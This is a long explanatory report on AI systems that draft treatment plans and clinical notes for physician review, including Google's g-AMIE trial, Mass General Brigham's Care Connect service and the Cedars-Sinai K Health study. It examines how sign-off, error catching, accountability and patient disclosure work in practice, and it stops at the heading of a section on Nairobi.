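# AI-drafted treatment plans under physician review: sign-off, error tracing, accountability and patient trust in hospitals

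## What these systems do and why a physician signs

Hospitals and health systems now use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft discharge summaries, replies to patients' questions and, less often, treatment plans, all of which clinicians used to write themselves. A treatment plan lists the tests, medicines, referrals, advice and follow-up proposed for one patient. A drafting system is software that writes any of these documents for a clinician to approve. Sign-off is the recorded act by which a licensed clinician accepts the draft and takes responsibility for it. The clinician who signs, called the reviewing clinician, is usually a physician but can be a nurse practitioner or another licensed professional.

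For example, a woman who has had two days of burning when she urinates might open her health system's app and describe the symptom. An AI agent, a system that carries out several steps by itself, asks about fever, back pain, pregnancy and allergies. The agent runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. It also reads her electronic health record, the hospital's digital file of her diagnoses, medicines and test results. It then writes a summary and proposes a plan for a simple urinary infection, with five days of the antibiotic nitrofurantoin and advice to seek care if a fever starts. If she reports fever and pain in her side, the agent should instead stop and hand her over to a human clinician, a step that hospitals call escalation.

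A physician opens the draft, compares it with the record, perhaps changes a line, and approves it. The prescription goes to the pharmacy only after that approval, as does a message to the patient portal, the website or app where patients read their records and write to their clinicians. Three days later the agent asks the patient whether the burning has gone. Real services vary this pattern. At Care Connect, which is part of Mass General Brigham in Boston, an AI agent questions the patient before a physician takes over.

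Hospitals had electronic records and patient portals well before language models arrived. TechTarget's *ONC issues final data brief on EHR adoption, highlights market consolidation* reports that the share of US hospitals with at least a basic electronic record rose from under 10% in 2008 to 99% in 2018, and one company, Epic, now supplies half of all hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain* reports that 92% of hospitals offered patients secure messaging by 2024. A drafting system can therefore show its text on the screen where the physician already works, with the approval button beside it.

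The physician has to check the draft on that screen for two kinds of error, hallucinations and omissions. In the example, she has never met the patient, and the summary she reads comes from the same software as the plan. A hallucination is a statement in the draft that nothing in the record or the conversation supports, such as "no drug allergies" when the agent never asked. A careful reader can at least see the statement and check it. An omission is relevant information that the draft leaves out. If the patient's last blood test showed failing kidneys, nitrofurantoin would be a poor choice, but a draft that left out the result would still look sound. To catch the omission, the physician has to search the record for something the draft gives her no reason to suspect.

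### Before, during or after

The example uses approval before release, usually called asynchronous review. The physician reads the case after the AI's conversation with the patient has ended and before any advice goes out, so an objection can still prevent harm. Treatment plans, new prescriptions, discharge summaries and replies in the clinician's name usually fall under this arrangement, as do visit notes, which the clinician signs into the record. The drawback is a queue, because each item has to wait until someone has read it.

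A clinician can instead watch the conversation live and step in when it goes wrong. This takes about as much of her time as holding the consultation herself, which removes most of the reason for buying the software. Live supervision mainly makes sense in early trials, when researchers do not yet know how a conversational system will behave with real patients.

Retrospective review means checking all decisions, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect. It suits repetitive tasks that seem low-risk, such as sending a check-in message after discharge or renewing a medicine the patient already takes. Pilots in Utah are testing such renewals. The reviewer can find a bad pattern and stop it, but only after it has affected some patients.

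These positions were easier to distinguish when software made one recommendation at a time. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a background report for a meeting of the American Medical Association (AMA), describes newer systems that generate a hypothesis, suggest tests and propose a plan in sequence. An early error can carry through to a result that is internally consistent but clinically wrong. A physician who approves only the last step may not have seen the earlier steps it depends on.

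### The comparison with junior staff

Physicians signed for other people's work long before AI drafted treatment plans. In a teaching hospital, a resident, a qualified doctor still in specialist training, examines the patient and writes the note. The senior physician adds a statement that she saw the patient or discussed the case, and signs. Her signature makes her answerable for the plan, and the resident can learn from her corrections. Her signed statement also supports billing, because Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, generally pays for a teaching physician's service only if she took part in the care and the record shows it. Many states let nurse practitioners practice without a physician's signature, while others require an agreement with a collaborating physician, who may have to review a share of their charts.

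This arrangement is often loose. A senior physician may sign a resident's note hours after treatment has begun, and chart review is retrospective by design. Co-signing works tolerably well because of the conditions around it, many of which do not carry over to software.

A senior physician reviewing a resident's plan relies partly on knowing the resident. She knows what a third-year resident has studied and which examinations she has passed, and she has seen this one handle other patients, so she knows roughly what to double-check. She also assumes that a resident who can explain a rare disease will probably not miss an obvious drug interaction. That assumption is unsafe with language models. The Digital Medicine Society cites models that score 84 to 90% on tests of medical knowledge, 45 to 69% on clinical decision tasks and only 40 to 50% on patient-safety evaluations. The society warns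 that much of the published literature describes systems no longer in use, so these levels are probably out of date. The gap between knowledge and decision-making matters more to a supervisor, because a draft's fluency is weak evidence that the plan is safe.

A resident has also seen the patient in person. She can report that the patient looked worse than you would expect from the numbers, and say when she is unsure. A drafting system has only the typed conversation and the record, and whether it flags uncertainty depends on its design.

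Accountability carries over even less. A state board can revoke a nurse practitioner's license, a patient can sue her, and she has to face the supervising physician the next morning, so she has reasons to be careful before anyone reviews her work. Software has no license and faces no such consequences. The company that sells it may have money and reputation at stake, but it does not see the patient or sign the plan. The clinician who reviews a software draft may therefore be the only person on the clinical side who answers for it, while a resident would share that responsibility.

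The software does have some advantages over a resident. A hospital can test a drafting system on a thousand old cases before using it on patients, which it cannot do with a resident, and the software does not get tired. Supervisors can also learn the system's tendencies, although a new model version may make that knowledge outdated.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested g-AMIE, a research system that interviews patients but must leave individual medical advice to a physician who reviews the case afterwards. In simulated consultations based on 60 scripted cases, the study compared the system with two human groups working under the same rule and review: primary care physicians in one, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the other. The software withheld advice in 90.0% of consultations, and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants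 did so in 91.7%. The primary care physicians broke the rule more often, as might be expected, since they routinely give advice. The software scored 64.2% on drawing out the full set of warning symptoms, against 40.0% and 51.7% for the human groups.

The software, then, conducted interviews about as well as people whose work physicians already oversee. But the cases were simulated, and the clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way. All three groups also missed a good deal of information, so a physician reviewing any group's work could not have assumed that the history was complete.

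### How common this is

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and early February 2026, 72% said they use at least one AI tool and another 9% were unsure which tools their practice offers. The AMA's press release, *AMA: AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, counts both groups when it reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* (2026), a policy paper from the company behind ChatGPT, repeats the higher figure, stating that more than four in five physicians use AI for at least one purpose. Even 72% is a large increase from 48% in 2024, though the AMA lengthened its list of uses and began counting partial responses between the two surveys.

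A newer survey shows a similar pattern, with more than half of physicians now using AI daily (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). The figure comes from Doximity, an online network for physicians that also sells them AI tools, so it may overstate use.

The best source on hospitals is the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey, which federal researchers analyze. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) draws on answers that 2,203 hospitals gave between April and October 2025. It reports that about 77% of hospitals used generative AI, the kind that produces new text. The paper describes this as more than double the previous year's rate, but the 2024 figure of 31.5%, from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson,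 Nong and Richwine, 2025), covered only generative AI built into the health record. The matching figure for 2025 is 61%, so hospitals' use of built-in generative AI roughly doubled. The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept the AI questions in its 2026 questionnaire.

The uses differ a great deal in how common they are:

| What the AI does | Share reporting it | Who reported |
|---|---|---|
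| Writes visit notes from a recording of the visit | 73% | Hospitals, 2025 |
| Drafts patient-portal messages | 42% | Hospitals, 2025 |
| Drafts discharge summaries | 34% | Hospitals, 2025 |
| Writes discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 30% | Physicians, 2026 |
| Drafts replies to portal messages | 19% | Physicians, 2026 |
| Assists with diagnosis | 17% | Physicians, 2026 |

The hospital rows come from Richwine and colleagues, and the physician rows come from the American Medical Association. A hospital counts as a user if the tool runs anywhere in the building, which is one reason the percentages are higher for hospitals than for individual physicians.

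The most common use is note-taking. The software listens to the visit and writes up what the physician and patient said, which is called ambient documentation. Because the physician was present, she can check the note against her memory. She can't check a drafted treatment plan this way if the software interviewed the patient, as it did in the urinary infection case.

Neither survey isolates plan drafting. The AMA groups care plans with discharge instructions and progress notes in one item, so the share using AI for care plans is at most 30% and could be far lower. In the hospital survey, 41% said they use AI to "recommend treatments", but the questionnaire lists this under predictive AI and gives the example of finding similar patients and their outcomes, which is closer to a statistical lookup than to a written plan. The published questions on AI use also cover only whether a hospital uses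 a tool, not who reads the output before a patient sees it, so the national figures cannot show how many drafts a clinician reviews.

The gap between announcement and use has been even wider for AI agents. KLAS, a firm that surveys health care organizations about their software, heard from more than 3,000 people for a 2025 report. According to TechTarget's *KLAS: Ambient speech remains healthcare's top AI use case*, only 17 of them mentioned agents, and only one organization reported active use. That number has presumably grown since. Vendors' own examples are often more modest than the word "agent" suggests. OpenAI, the seller, describes a pilot at the AdventHealth hospital group in which software turned transcripts of follow-up calls into notes, cutting the work from 10–20 minutes a call to about 5. Staff made the calls and checked the notes. The saving is useful, but the pilot did not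 involve treatment plans. According to the Digital Medicine Society, roughly 60% of pilots never reach sustained use.

### What the signature has to do

Hospitals, physicians' groups and vendors largely agree that a human clinician should remain responsible for the decision. OpenAI takes that position, and the Digital Medicine Society reports that legal and professional standards already support it. This arrangement benefits nearly everyone involved, though perhaps not the physician who signs. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions that would make them trust and adopt AI, they ranked clear rules on liability first.

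Research needs to establish whether a clinician's approval makes the draft safe, makes someone answerable for it and justifies the patient's trust. Approval can do one of these without the others. A physician who approves a plan after ten seconds may be fully answerable for it without having made it any safer. A plan may also be safe because the software did well, in which case the signature only recorded who was answerable. Crediting the physician with a plan's safety requires knowing how often reviewers catch errors and what they miss. The Digital Medicine Society says that "human in the loop" describes a position in a workflow, and that oversight depends on whether the clinician has the time, information and authority to overrule the software.

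Patients can decide whether to trust this arrangement only if they know about it. Disclosure means telling a patient that AI took part in producing advice, a message or a decision. In a Pew Research Center survey, nearly half of US adults did not know whether AI had played any part in their care (Mukherjee, 2026, *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use*). Many patients who trust a message because a physician's name is on it may misunderstand how it was produced.

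## How a plan is drafted and handed to the physician

The most fully documented design for asynchronous review is g-AMIE (guardrailed AMIE), which Google published in July 2025. AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is the company's research system for medical conversation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes the software, the physician's screen and a simulated trial in enough detail to follow a case from the first question to the approval. Care Connect, at Mass General Brigham, treats real patients, but the hospital group has published far less about how it works, and the physician there normally talks to the patient as well.

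### From the first question to the draft message

g-AMIE uses three AI agents. One interviews the patient by typed text, another checks each reply before the patient sees it, and the third writes the note for the physician. All three run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model that newer versions have since surpassed.

The interviewing agent starts with a general history, asking what the problem is and how it began, then about other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Before each reply, it updates a summary of what the patient has said and uses it, along with the full conversation, to decide whether to ask more or move on. It moves on when it has enough information for a first list of possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis) or reaches a preset limit on turns.

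The agent then tests that list by asking more questions. For the woman with burning urination, the list might include a bladder infection and a kidney infection, and asking about pain in her side would help distinguish them. After each answer, the agent revises the list, which the patient does not see, and looks for the question most likely to distinguish the remaining diagnoses. It stops when one diagnosis looks firm enough or when it again reaches a turn limit, so some interviews can end without a firm diagnosis.

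Before ending the conversation, the agent reads its summary back, asks the patient to correct it, invites questions and explains that a physician will receive the transcript. The read-back is a sensible check on hallucinations, since the patient knows whether she said she had no allergies. It is probably less useful for catching omissions, because a patient may not know that an old kidney test matters to the choice of antibiotic and so have no reason to mention it.

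Patients ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may well answer. To prevent this, Google uses a guardrail agent in addition to instructions. The agent screens every reply for individual medical advice, which the paper defines as a diagnosis specific to the patient or a recommendation about their tests, medicines, referrals or habits. If the agent finds such advice, it rewrites the reply, with at most three attempts per turn. When one patient actor asked whether her symptoms could mean cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged her worry and replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities.

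The boundary is blurry in practice. Google asked three medical students to label 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations, and they agreed on 80% of them. The guardrail agent later matched about 96% of the final labels, but that figure somewhat overstates its accuracy, because the labels came from the two students who agreed most often and Google used the same conversations to refine the agent's instructions. In the simulated trial, g-AMIE told one patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which only some clinicians would call advice. The evaluators found definite advice in none of g-AMIE's conversations, 15% of those held by primary care physicians, and 5% of those held by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Only one evaluator judged each conversation, so small differences in these figures mean little.

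Telling someone to go to the emergency department seems to count as advice under the same definition. If so, a patient with dangerous symptoms depends on how soon a physician opens the case. The simulation could not test this because the actors were not ill.

Once the interview ends, the note-writing agent turns the transcript into a SOAP note, a format that Lawrence Weed devised to make medical records more systematic and that physicians learn in training. The letters stand for its four parts, shown here with the urinary infection:

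- Subjective: what the patient reports, such as two days of burning, no fever, her past illnesses and her current medicines.
- Objective: what someone has measured or observed, such as her temperature, an examination or a laboratory result.
- Assessment: the likely diagnosis, the alternatives and the reasoning, here a simple bladder infection with a kidney infection as a less likely possibility.
- Plan: the next steps, here five days of nitrofurantoin and advice to seek care if a fever starts.

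The agent first writes the Subjective and Objective parts, which summarize the conversation. It then writes the Assessment and Plan, which require clinical reasoning, and finishes with a draft message that explains the proposed diagnosis and next steps to the patient. Working in stages follows how physicians reason and makes the model less likely to omit a fact from the middle of a long conversation.

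It also lets an early mistake spread. In one simulated case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then wrote in its note that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A physician could have found the error only by checking the transcript or asking the patient.

The Objective section was the thinnest and was often empty, because in the trial g-AMIE worked from the conversation alone and could record only what patients reported. The human groups wrote better Objective sections. A hospital system that reads the electronic record could fill the gap, but the physician would then also need to know which results the software had read and which it had skipped.

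### The review screen

Google designed the physician's screen with 10 outpatient physicians, who had between 6 and more than 30 years of experience. In separate hour-long video calls, the researchers asked each physician to sketch an ideal screen and to think of the AI as a resident checking in by text message. All 10 wanted the SOAP format. They also wanted to read the original conversation and edit the note.

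The finished screen, which the paper calls the clinician cockpit, has the patient's main complaint across the top. The transcript is on the left, the four parts of the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit every part of the note and the draft message, but not the transcript. Below the message, she can either send it, which counts as her sign-off in this design, or arrange a follow-up consultation, for which the screen supplies a standard message.

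The paper illustrates the screen with a real case from the simulation. The note for that case did not mention that the patient might require inpatient care as a next step, and the study's scoring scheme treats such an omission as a failure to meet the expected standard of care. The physician has to recognize from her own medical knowledge that the patient may need to be in hospital, because comparing the note with the transcript would not reveal the omission.

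If she does notice, neither button suits the situation well. She can rewrite the message to send the patient to hospital, or ask for a follow-up consultation and accept the delay. Google interviewed seven of the reviewing physicians after the trial, and they asked for more choices, including phoning the patient directly, scheduling tests and calling an ambulance. According to the paper, reviewers might have made different decisions with a more flexible screen. Reviewers often edited drafts to add a missing test or move the patient to a higher level of care, whether software or a person had written the draft.

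### Testing the arrangement with actors

For each of the trial's 60 cases, one actor played the patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician and once with either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant. The human groups were 20 physicians with a median of 4.5 years in practice, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Like the software, they interviewed the patient by text and then wrote a SOAP note and a message. Under British guidance, physician assistants are expected to handle the conditions in only half of the cases independently.

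Another 20 physicians, who had experience supervising colleagues and a median of 12 years in practice, reviewed the drafts on the cockpit screen. They did not know who or what had written each draft, and were told to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome. A further 19 physicians then scored the interviews, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
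|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Evaluators rated the reviewed case favorably overall | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Evaluators rated it poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

Cases drafted by the software were better after review than cases drafted by either human group, but the plans were much weaker than the diagnoses. An AI grader, which also scored the diagnoses in the table, compared each plan with the next steps the case writers had listed. On average, g-AMIE's plans covered 38.5% of those steps, and the human groups' plans covered 33 to 34%. A plan can omit a listed step and still be safe, so a missing step is not necessarily an error, but the figures suggest that a reviewer has more to add to a plan than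 to a diagnosis. The software was best at recommending tests, while the nurse practitioners and physician assistants were better at arranging suitable follow-up.

The reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit the Plan section in half of g-AMIE's cases. But the evaluators judged that the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Edits tended to improve the follow-up advice and worsen the choice of tests. The evaluators endorsed the reviewer's decision in half of g-AMIE's cases, and in another 43.3% they thought the reviewer had not edited the patient's message appropriately.

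Some of this may be an artifact of the scoring. A draft that starts good has more room to get worse, and the human groups' weaker drafts did improve with editing. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for instance by cutting the argument for the diagnosis, and an evaluator may have marked the shorter version down even if a busy colleague would have preferred it. Reviewers and evaluators may also have pictured clinics with different tests available. Some edits clearly helped. In its own analysis of the edits, Google found that reviewers consistently corrected hallucinations, and one reviewer added safety advice missing from the patient's message.

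Even so, the trial gives little reason to credit the reviewer with the quality of the final cases, because most of it was already present in the draft. Hospitals will also face a problem that this trial could not have detected, because its reviewers did not know who had written the draft. A physician who knows that software wrote the plan may accept it despite contrary information in front of her, which researchers call automation bias.

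Reviewing a g-AMIE case took slightly longer than reviewing one from the human groups, probably because its notes were longer. The review took about 40% less physician time than a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. However, this comparison spans two studies, and most physicians don't see patients by text, so the time saved over an ordinary spoken visit could be quite different. The physicians Google interviewed found the editing tiring. They felt they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department at once, and complained that the patient's history often arrived as one large paragraph.

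Comparisons with the human groups need the most caution. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* warns that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do, because Google built the workflow around an AI system. Physicians usually learn to form a diagnosis while they take the history. In the study, they had to take the history by text and keep any diagnosis to themselves, without training in the task. Their shorter notes may reflect a time-saving habit that serves them well in a real clinic.

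The trial also had no group of physicians who saw the patients in their usual way, so it cannot show that the software and a reviewer together do better than a physician who sees the patient herself. It does support the claim that software can give a reviewer a good draft under these rules. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the trial. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston have since tried AMIE with real patients. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the 98 patients in the analysis also had a primary care appointment, so that study did not test approval from a screen alone.

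### Care Connect

Mass General Brigham, the largest hospital group in Massachusetts, opened Care Connect in September 2025. About 15,000 of its patients had no primary care provider at the time. This figure does not measure how many people use the service.

One of those patients was Tammy MacDonald, whose physician had died suddenly that August. She called 10 practices while her blood pressure medicine was running out, according to KFF Health News' *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only*. None was taking new patients, and a few quoted waits of up to two years. She downloaded the Care Connect app and spent about 10 minutes typing to an AI agent about why she wanted to see a physician. The software sent a summary to a primary care physician, whom she saw by video a day or two later. The software also gives the physician a suggested diagnosis and treatment plan.

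K Health, a New York company, developed the software. Southwick (2026), in *Mass General Brigham's strategy is 'enabled by AI'*, reports that the company also provides the physicians, while Mass General Brigham's *24/7 Virtual Primary Care* promises patients appointments with the hospital group's own providers. Both could be accurate if K Health recruits physicians who then practice under the hospital's name. That would put the reviewers in an odd position, because the company selling the drafts would also supply the people who check them.

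The service started with twelve physicians, who logged in from around the country and covered it day and night. Its physicians treat colds, rashes, sprains and urinary infections, as well as asthma, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure, anxiety and depression. Patients can use the service for a single urgent problem or make one of the remote physicians their permanent primary care provider. The hospital group sends patients to its own clinics and laboratories for tests, and excludes anyone who needs emergency care or a physical examination.

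KFF Health News reports that by mid-December 2025, each physician was seeing 40 to 50 patients a day. Over an eight-hour shift, that would leave roughly 10 to 12 minutes per patient to read the summary, talk with the patient, decide on a plan and finish the record. The AI interview presumably makes this pace possible, because the physician does not have to start the history from scratch.

The hospital group planned to open Care Connect to every insured resident of Massachusetts and New Hampshire in February 2026, and to hire more physicians as demand required. In March, its chief information and digital officer, Jane Moran, told Southwick that some patients who already had a primary care physician were regularly using the service because it was more convenient. By August, Mass General Brigham's *Primary Care* listed virtual care as a standing option alongside office visits, as well as "bridge"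 care for people waiting to see a new physician.

The partnership was still running in December, when *Health systems turn to AI-enabled virtual primary care to close access gaps* (Shryock, 2026) named Mass General Brigham among K Health's partners. The article also reports that Tampa General Hospital in Florida will open a similar service in early 2027. The 12 physicians and their 40 to 50 daily patients appear to be the latest public figures, so Care Connect's current size is unknown.

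### The physicians' objections

Some of the strongest criticism has come from Mass General Brigham's own primary care physicians, and much of it is about money. In *Can artificial intelligence help with a primary care provider shortage?*, Bebinger (2025) reports that Michael Barnett, a physician there, believes spending on a cheaper virtual service will damage morale and drive more physicians out. That would worsen the shortage the service is meant to relieve. Other physicians fear a gradual loss of office visits. The hospital group has pledged $400 million to primary care over five years, which includes the Care Connect contract. Ron Walls, the chief operating officer, would not disclose the contract's cost. Barnett and several other critics are involved in a union drive, so they have a stake in how the money is spent, but they may still be right about the effect.

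Walls replied that Care Connect is one of several measures, and that the group is also recruiting physicians and has increased staff support for those it has. Helen Ireland, the physician who manages Care Connect, said that it does not replace office visits and that most patients still have them. Neither reply settles the dispute, because if physicians keep leaving, a service meant to fill a gap could become the only primary care many patients can get.

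CBS News' *Can't find a doctor?* reports that Andrew Warren, another physician in the group, asked who oversees the software and what happens to the data that patients enter. Ireland has said that physicians still make all decisions about care, but that leaves open how closely they check the draft and who would notice if the software kept making the same mistake. Moran describes an executive committee for AI at the hospital group and a separate committee that looks at safety and ethics. This is a partial answer, since she did not describe what the committees check in Care Connect.

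Steven Lin, chief of primary care at Stanford University School of Medicine, and K Health, which sells the software, also disagree about which patients the service suits. Lin considers it safest for urgent problems such as respiratory and urinary infections, rashes and minor injuries. He thinks people with several chronic conditions do better with a physician who sees them regularly. K Health says that patients with complex conditions are receiving safe and effective care, and that many of them have no alternative except an emergency room.

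Lin concedes that he would rather such patients had care, if it can be safe, than go without. That argument is strong for MacDonald, who faced a two-year wait, but much weaker for the patients Moran mentioned, who already have a physician and choose Care Connect for convenience.

### From the draft to the decision

The two systems give the physician different starting points. A g-AMIE reviewer opens the transcript, the complete note and the draft message together, so she sees the software's conclusion before forming her own. A Care Connect physician receives a summary before a video visit. At the launch, Walls said the intake is complete by the time the physician sees the patient, according to *Can AI fix primary care?* in Becker's Hospital Review. In its May 2026 announcement of a contract with Penn Medicine, K Health described a draft chart that is already in the patient's record when the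 consultation begins.

It is less clear whether the physician looks at the suggested plan. Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles also uses K Health's software, and in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) could not tell whether physicians there had viewed the AI's recommendations. One of the study's senior authors said in ConsultantLive's *Cedars Sinai study finds AI tool could improve care* that it was uncertain whether the physicians had scrolled down far enough to see them. If Care Connect uses a similar layout, some of its physicians may decide without reading the software's plan. They would avoid being swayed by a bad suggestion but lose the benefit of a good one.

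Speaking to the patient matters more than the layout. A physician on video can ask about kidney disease herself, and she may notice that a patient who typed "a bit short of breath" can barely finish a sentence. The g-AMIE reviewer has to request a follow-up consultation to learn anything not on her screen, and reviewers did so in only 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases. After a video visit, the physician approves a plan based partly on her own questions, whereas a g-AMIE reviewer who sends the message accepts an interview she did not conduct.

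Not every request to Care Connect reaches a physician. When MacDonald wanted travel vaccinations, she dealt only with the chatbot before going to the travel clinic. That seems reasonable for booking a vaccination, because clinic staff see the patient next, but the published accounts do not explain how the service decides which requests need a physician.

The conversation takes up the physician's time, but for both systems the evidence doesn't establish how much. Google timed its reviewers in a simulation, with no patients waiting and no queue of other drafts. For Care Connect, the daily patient count limits how long a physician can spend on each case, but it doesn't show how she divides that time between the patient and the draft, or how often she changes the proposed plan. Electronic records generally log when a user opens and signs a document, so the hospital group could probably find out.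 It would be useful to know how long each physician spends on the summary before the call, how often she opens the full transcript, and whether both drop on days when she sees 50 patients instead of 40.

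## How good the plans are and whether patients do better

How closely a physician needs to check a draft depends partly on how good the draft is. The g-AMIE trial measured the quality of drafts using actors as patients, so it could not measure whether patients recovered. Researchers in Boston and Los Angeles have compared AI plans with clinicians' decisions for real patients, and two larger studies in Nairobi also followed patients after they left the clinic.

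### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center from April to November 2025. One hundred adults who had booked an urgent appointment exchanged text messages with AMIE up to five days before the visit. AMIE asked about the problem, then offered a list of possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The treating clinician received the transcript and a summary.

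AMIE also wrote a treatment plan for each patient, but the researchers stored the plans for a later comparison and didn't show them to the patients or the treating clinicians. Patients who asked could hear about possible next steps during the chat, but nobody at the clinic had a plan to edit or approve. The study therefore tests the quality of AMIE's plans, not how well physicians review them.

Two patients never had their appointments. For the other 98, the researchers took the clinicians' plans from the medical record and used a language model to put them and AMIE's plans into the same format. Three internists then rated each case without knowing which plan was AMIE's. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in their scores for safety or appropriateness, but the clinicians' plans scored higher on practicality and cost-effectiveness.

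The safety result is weaker than it appears. Dangerous plans are rare, so a study of 98 patients could easily miss a difference. The blinding was also imperfect. Raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses.

The two sides also had different information. The clinicians could examine the patient and read the record, and most also had AMIE's summary. AMIE had only the typed conversation. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this led AMIE to keep more diagnoses open and propose a less economical set of tests. If so, access to the record should improve the plans, but that would need testing. Until then, a physician reviewing AMIE's plans would have to remove unnecessary tests as well as look for missing ones.

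AMIE's list of diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the first item on the list was correct in 56%. The researchers established the final diagnosis by reading each patient's record eight weeks after the visit. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so it depended on a clinician's judgment, and the treating clinician had often read AMIE's list before forming one. Some of the agreement between the list and the final diagnosis may therefore be due to AMIE's influence on the clinician.

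AMIE's confidence in its leading diagnoses rose as a conversation went on, whether or not they were correct. A high confidence score would therefore give a reviewing clinician little reason to check the draft less carefully.

A supervising physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen, with camera and microphone off. The supervisor could stop the chat if the patient asked, or if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress or clinically dangerous content. No supervisor stopped a conversation, but supervisors spoke to patients about the chat three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation had not yet happened.

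None of the 100 conversations was stopped, which is encouraging, but by a standard statistical rule the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also at fairly low risk, since clinic staff had already judged that none needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. The study therefore couldn't show how AMIE would handle a patient who needed emergency care.

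The patients filled in a questionnaire about their general attitudes to AI before the chat, after it and after the clinic visit. Their attitudes became more positive after the chat and stayed that way. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change AMIE caused. Before the second questionnaire, the supervising physician had talked with each patient, answered questions and corrected any errors she noticed. A reassuring conversation with her might have improved the patients' view of the software. The participants were also paid volunteers, and about a quarter had already used a chatbot for their own health.

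Even among these volunteers, fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy, though most would be happy to use it again. People may find a system useful without trusting it much, and a score for general attitudes to AI can fail to show that. Alphabet funded this study too.

### AI advice and physicians' decisions at Cedars-Sinai

Zeltzer and colleagues compared the initial advice from K Health's software with physicians' final decisions in 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai's virtual clinic in June and July 2024. The patients had respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. Each answered about 25 questions in five minutes, and the software then suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. Unlike AMIE, which is a language model, K Health's software combined several statistical models, trained on past visits,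 with rules based on medical guidelines.

In 57% of visits, the physician's decision matched the software's advice on every point. Four experienced physicians rated the advice and the decision in all 199 visits where the two differed and in a sample of the others. The researchers weighted these ratings to represent all 461 visits and report that the software's advice was optimal in 77.1% and the physicians' decisions in 67.1%. The raters considered 2.8% of the software's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions potentially harmful, a difference that could be due to chance.

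The software did best on urinary symptoms, where the raters preferred its advice in 40.8% of visits and the physician's decision in 9.2%. Across all the visits, it seemed better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines, while physicians were better at adjusting when the patient said something new on the video call, which took place after the software had made its recommendations. The scoring favored the software somewhat because an "optimal" plan had to follow the guidelines, although the raters could allow for a patient's circumstances.

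The results are hard to interpret because nobody knows whether the physicians scrolled down to the software's advice. Raters preferred the advice in 20.8% of visits and the physician's decision in 11.3%. If the physicians always read the advice, they made the plan worse nearly twice as often as they improved it, by the raters' judgment. If they never read it, the figures compare the software with unaided physicians and don't measure the effect of review. The physicians probably read the advice in some visits, but there is no way to tell from the study how many.

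Shahriar, who was completing his training in internal medicine at the University of Chicago, generally welcomes such tools but raises several objections in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*. He points out that the study covered simple complaints in a simple setting. The software also withheld its advice in 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records, because K Health designed it to do so when it could not determine whether the patient needed an emergency department. This is a sensible safety feature, but it removes some of the hardest cases from the comparison, and the physicians still had to treat those patients.

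A bigger problem is that the raters were K Health employees who knew which recommendations came from the software. The company also paid for the study, and Cedars-Sinai is its partner in the clinic. The academic and hospital researchers led the interpretation, but they couldn't remove any bias already in the scores.

Shahriar also notes that the first two raters disagreed substantially in 114 of the 199 visits where the software and the physician differed, so a third rater had to join them. These visits were mostly for coughs, colds and urinary complaints. If experienced physicians who spend about 20 minutes on such a case can't agree whether a plan is good, a busy reviewer has no clear standard for checking a draft. The study is reasonable evidence that the software gave useful advice for common complaints, but much weaker evidence of how far it outperformed the physicians. The researchers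 did not measure whether the software's or the physicians' plans made patients better.

### Nairobi, where the AI checks the clinician

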